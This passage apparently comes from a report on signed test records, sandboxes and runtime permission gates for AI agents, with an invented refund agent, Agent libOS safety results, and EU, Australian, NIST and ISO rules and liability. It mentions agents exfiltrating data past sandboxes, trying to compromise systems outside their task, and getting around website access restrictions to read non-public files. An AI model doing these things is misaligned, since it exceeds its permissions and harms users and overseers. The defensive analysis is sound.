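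The refund shop could compare the gate's log every hour with an independent record, such as its payment provider's statement. A payment that appears only on the statement means that something bypassed the gate or that the log is incomplete. The comparison won't reveal stolen data, so the shop would also need a separate firewall whose traffic records it can check against the sandbox's log.

### When testing and production use different sandboxes

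The sandbox's isolation is one of the conditions of a test, so a strict sandbox can hide a fault. Suppose the refund agent's scripts had no network access during testing, and one of them tried to send a customer's address to an outside server. The attempt would fail, and the grader, which checks only payouts, would pass the run. In production, with network access, the same script would send the address. The test record should therefore include blocked attempts as well as completed actions.

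Simulated tools also remove the consequences of an action. A real refund may trigger an email, return an item to stock and change the balance that the agent reads before its next decision. If the simulated payment tool only replies "paid", the test does not cover those effects.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) separates the two kinds of evidence. In three scenarios, the system made real calls to a local service, and the test compared the service's data before and after. In another 80, no tool ran, and the test checked only whether the design would handle the case. All 83 passed, but only the first three provide evidence about actual effects, and they used made-up email, customer and calendar data.

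The software around the model also affects how it behaves. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the model did so less than 1% as often in the production version of OpenAI's coding agent, with its usual instructions, as in the simpler research setup. Production was safer than the test in that case, but it could be less safe if a company tests with every safeguard on and later removes some to save time.

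### Testing the boundary itself

Agent libOS checks permissions at the point where an action would affect a file, a program or a remote service. Its safety suite has 33 tasks, some of which test whether an agent can gain more access by loading skills, creating tools or starting further agents. Zhang also ran the suite with parts of the system removed, and with a simple wrapper around the tools in place of the full system.

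| Version | Tasks that stayed safe | Unauthorized effects |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 33 of 33 | 0 of 119 |
| Without the approval step | 33 of 33 | 0 of 118 |
| Without limits on what new agents inherit | 32 of 33 | 1 of 120 |
| Without separate memory areas | 31 of 33 | 2 of 121 |
| Simple tool wrapper | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 |

Removing the approval step made no difference to safety, so no task in the suite depended on that step alone. Approval may still matter in real use, but this suite can't show whether it does.

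Zhang warns that the results describe only these tasks and don't estimate the risk in open-ended use. The tasks followed scripts, so no model was looking for a way around the checks. The wrapper was a deliberately simple comparison and doesn't represent real sandboxes. All 12 runs in a separate test with a real model were safe, but if the runs were independent, that result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 22%. Agent libOS isn't a kernel sandbox, and Zhang advises running programs that need stronger isolation in containers or small virtual machines. In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) describe their own system, which combines permission levels, user confirmation and sandboxed execution, but they claim no formal safety guarantee for it.

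For the refund agent's scripts, a test record could describe the isolation like this, again with invented details:

```
Isolation during test:  virtual machine, no network
Real side effects:      none
Blocked attempts:       2, both to an outside server
Isolation probes:       13 tried, 13 stopped, November 2, 2026
Independent check:      firewall log, no unexplained traffic
```

If the shop now wants to run the scripts in a container with internet access, the first entry doesn't match, so the gate can keep the network closed. The third entry gives the developers a reason to leave it closed until they know what the two scripts were trying to send.

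## Which laws and official guidance call for such records?

Several laws and official guides ask organizations to test AI systems and keep records of them. Very few ask anyone to consult the test results before an agent acts. Four demands are easy to confuse:

- keep documentation of tests, such as the results of the refund agent's 300 scenarios
- log what the agent does, including every refund it pays
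- control the agent's access, for example by keeping it out of the customer database
- make permission depend on test evidence, for example by capping refunds at $200 because nobody has tested larger ones

A shop could document its tests, log every payment and restrict its agent's access, and still let the agent pay $600 to a customer who writes in Spanish.

### Voluntary guidance and standards

The closest official match is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), nonbinding advice that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend keeping comprehensive logs, giving agents only the permissions they need, and using a central service to recheck identity and authorization for every request. They also want agents to prove cryptographically that they are running the expected,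 unmodified code.

In their guidance on gradual deployment, the agencies advise organizations to use continuous evaluation to decide when to widen an agent's scope and when to reduce its autonomy and access after failures. They don't specify a test record, who should sign it, or a check that uses it to permit or block actions, so an organization could follow this advice by reviewing test results at a monthly meeting.

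One of the agencies' scenarios resembles the refund shop. A customer-support agent uses another company's scheduling component, which received broad access at startup. An attacker takes over the component, exploits permissions that nobody rechecks, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies call this a stale "allow" decision. A gate that read the test record only at startup would have the same weakness.

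For now, the agencies want organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They warn that reliably validating an agent's security is "nearly impossible" because small changes in wording can alter test results and tests only partly reflect real conditions. A failed test is still a good reason to withdraw an agent's permissions, although these limits make a pass a poor reason to grant them.

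NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demonstration project on identifying agents, controlling their access and logging their actions. It also proposes tracking the provenance of prompts and data so that policies can take it into account, but it does not tie permission to test results. The project would cover agents inside an organization but not those from untrusted outside sources.

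*Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (The Box Commons, 2026) asks NIST to go further, arguing that agents should need a behavioral safety certification before they may act in sensitive contexts. This proposal comes from outside NIST and is one of more than 600 formal responses to the concept paper, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard for how an organization manages AI. Its controls include documenting how the organization tests its AI systems and keeping event logs. Zuplo, a company that sells gateways for agents' tool calls, describes it as a governance standard, not a technical control, but expects auditors to ask which agent did what, when and on whose behalf. Certification covers the organization's management system, so a runtime gate can't use it to check whether a particular version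 of an agent passed its tests.

### Binding law

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its strictest rules apply only to high-risk systems. These are certain safety-related products and components, and systems for listed purposes in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The refund agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that ranked the shop's job applicants would be.

The provider of such an agent must test it before sale and design it to log events automatically. The technical documentation must include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. These reports resemble signed test records, but assessors and regulators read them, and no rule requires software to check them before the agent acts.

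The Act requires providers to show evidence that a system meets the high-risk rules, through a conformity assessment, before they can sell it. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers carry out this assessment themselves for every listed area except biometrics, which may require an outside body. Like an admission check, the assessment takes place before the agent starts work and can't take a particular action into account.

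None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed purposes, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. An agent that changes every week could lose the exemption quickly.

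From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes this as the first US state law of its kind. The requirement does not apply to a shop that builds an agent from one of these models.

Tuan and Sanyal state that Vietnam's AI law, in effect since March 2026, requires AI in banking and insurance to be verified before deployment, with compliance due in September 2027. They propose a system for such verification, so they have an interest in this reading. Even by their account, the law does not specify how to verify an agent.

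The table compares the instruments that address these demands in most detail.

| Instrument | Force | Test documentation | Action logs | Access control | Permission tied to test evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six agencies' joint guidance | Voluntary, May 2026 | Asks for tests, sets no record | Yes | Yes, for every request | Yes, when changing autonomy |
| NIST concept paper | Draft for comment, February 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
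| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | Yes | Yes | Left to the organization | Not for individual actions |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | Yes | General security and oversight duties | Only before sale or first use |

### Does "substantial modification" fit an agent that changes every week?

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains that this means a change that the first assessment didn't foresee, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk rules or alters the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. Schnurr works through less obvious cases with a hiring tool:

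| Change to the hiring tool | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| The employer also uses it for promotions, and adds staff data and video analysis | Probably |
| The employer retrains it on the latest 12 months of applications | Unclear, since accuracy may shift between groups of applicants |
| The employer lowers the shortlist cut-off in the settings | Unclear, although it may change the system's risks |
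| The vendor replaces the underlying model, and accuracy changes significantly | Depends on what the first assessment anticipated |

A strict reading could require 52 assessments a year for an agent that changes every week. EU product guidance eases this by letting manufacturers skip repeat tests on aspects that a change doesn't affect. That works less well for a language model than for a machine with separate parts, because one new sentence in the model's instructions can alter its behavior in cases that seem unrelated.

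A loose reading has the opposite problem, because the provider decides how broadly to define the first assessment and could try to list so many possible changes that nothing later counts as unforeseen. The Act also has an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale, if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them. Schnurr adds that such changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

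Test records could make it possible to check those limits. For example, the provider of a hiring agent could state in its first assessment that it will edit the instructions weekly, and that each version must be tested on the same 1,000 cases and make no more than a set number of errors in any group of applicants. A version that passed would get a new signed record, and one that failed would trigger a new assessment. Whether regulators would accept such a plan may depend on guidelines that the Commission was still preparing in June 2026.

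Even then, small changes could add up to a substantial modification. Schnurr suggests periodic reviews to check for this, while acknowledging the extra work. Each review could compare the current version with the last fully tested one, as recommended earlier for the refund agent.

Some changes in risk involve no modification that anyone could assess. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to rate patients' surgical risk, and a second system uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. The vendor of the rating system makes it more accurate for elderly patients, which shifts the ratings. The alarm system may now perform worse, although nobody has changed it and neither system, considered on its own, has been substantially modified.

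A general-purpose agent may start without an assessed purpose. Suppose the shop's office assistant begins comparing job applicants during a broader task, though nobody decided to use it for hiring. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, the Commission's draft guidelines address agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. Schnurr considers it unresolved who is responsible when the agent's own behavior creates that purpose.

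The legal test therefore works much better for a deliberate change of purpose than for weekly edits. It also depends on someone noticing the change, which is difficult if the provider of a rented model can change it without announcing it. A gate can be stricter than the law and refuse any version without a current test record.

### Should machine-readable records be mandatory?

One argument for a legal duty is that it would make suppliers' testing easier to compare. If two suppliers describe their refund agents as "fully tested", a common format would show that one tried 500 attacks and the other none. Their pass rates still wouldn't be comparable, because the suppliers may have used different scenarios.

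Revocation is a stronger argument for machine-readable records. Suppose 500 shops use the same refund agent, and its developer discovers that the simulated payment tool used in testing was faulty. If the test record is machine-readable and every gate checks a shared revocation log, all 500 gates can lower their limits within minutes. With a PDF, the developer has to write to each shop, and some may not read the message. A shop also needs a way to stop its agent. In a survey by the security company Kiteworks, cited by Zuplo, 60% of organizations couldn't quickly terminate a misbehaving agent.

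For accountability, logs matter more than test records. An October 2026 opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine describes an OpenAI agent that got around access restrictions on an Australian government website on June 18 and read non-public files. Nobody notified the agency until September 10, 12 weeks later. The article recommends recording each authorization decision with the policy version, the relevant inputs and any human approval, because a written policy doesn't prove what permissions an agent had at the time. Such a log might have shortened the delay, but a test record would not have revealed the access.

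Voluntary records may also fail to spread. A shop gains little from publishing a record that its partners' gates can't read, and its partners have little reason to build such gates until enough shops publish records. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, identifies coordination gaps of this general kind, which neither markets nor voluntary standards close, but it doesn't recommend legislation.

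Cost is the most immediate objection. Having to repeat attack tests and human review every week could be too expensive for a small developer. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI partly because late standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

Lawmakers could also mandate a format too early. A form designed in 2023 would probably have had no entry for whether the model mentioned being tested. The European Union has already dropped a mandatory template for the plans that providers make to monitor high-risk systems after sale. The Commission will instead publish a voluntary template by September 2, 2027, so that providers can adapt their monitoring to their own organizations.

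A legal duty to keep such records could also encourage developers to treat testing as a formality, since those who need a PASSED result to sell an agent have more reason to write easy scenarios. Random reruns by an independent tester would guard against this better than adding more fields to the form.

Finally, a detailed record can help an attacker. The refund agent's record shows that nobody tried to trick the agent during testing, and a thief could use a list of its known failures to plan an attack. The developer could give the full record to gates and auditors and publish only its date, version and revocation status. But the rest becomes harder to keep secret as more customers use the agent.

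These objections apply more strongly to a detailed universal form than to a narrow duty. For agents that can cause serious losses, a law could require a few stable entries (version, date, tested limits, attacks tried and revocation status) and leave the choice of tests open.

### Who answers for harm when the record was valid?

Suppose the refund agent pays $180 to a thief. The gate allowed the payment because the agent's test record was genuine and current and covered the amount.

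Existing law can place responsibility on the organization that uses an AI system. Tuan and Sanyal cite Vietnam's anti-money-laundering law, under which the bank, not its software vendor, is liable if an agent misses a sanctions-list match. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information its chatbot gave about refunds, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Neither example settles what difference a valid test record would make.

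The AI Act assigns regulatory duties but doesn't determine who compensates a victim. According to Schnurr, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties, including the new assessment. The original provider must supply information and technical access, but the Act doesn't seem to require the company that made the change to tell the original provider about it.

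Organizations that follow official guidance still bear the risk themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners accept no liability for losses that result from relying on their guidance, and they advise organizations to define legal accountability for their agents in their own policies.

The rest is a matter for contracts and proposals. The Box Commons wants to link its proposed certification to insurance. A contract could also divide losses by cause, for example as follows:

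| What went wrong | Who could bear the loss |
|---|---|
| The tester signed false results | The tester |
| The record listed only English, but the shop's policy ignored language | The shop |
| The model changed without notice | The model's provider, if it had promised a fixed version |
| The record was accurate, and the agent made a rare mistake | The shop, which accepted that risk when it set the limit |

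This division is a suggestion, not current law, and it works only if the shop can establish the cause. The gate should therefore store the test record and policy version it used for each payment, since both may change before anyone complains.
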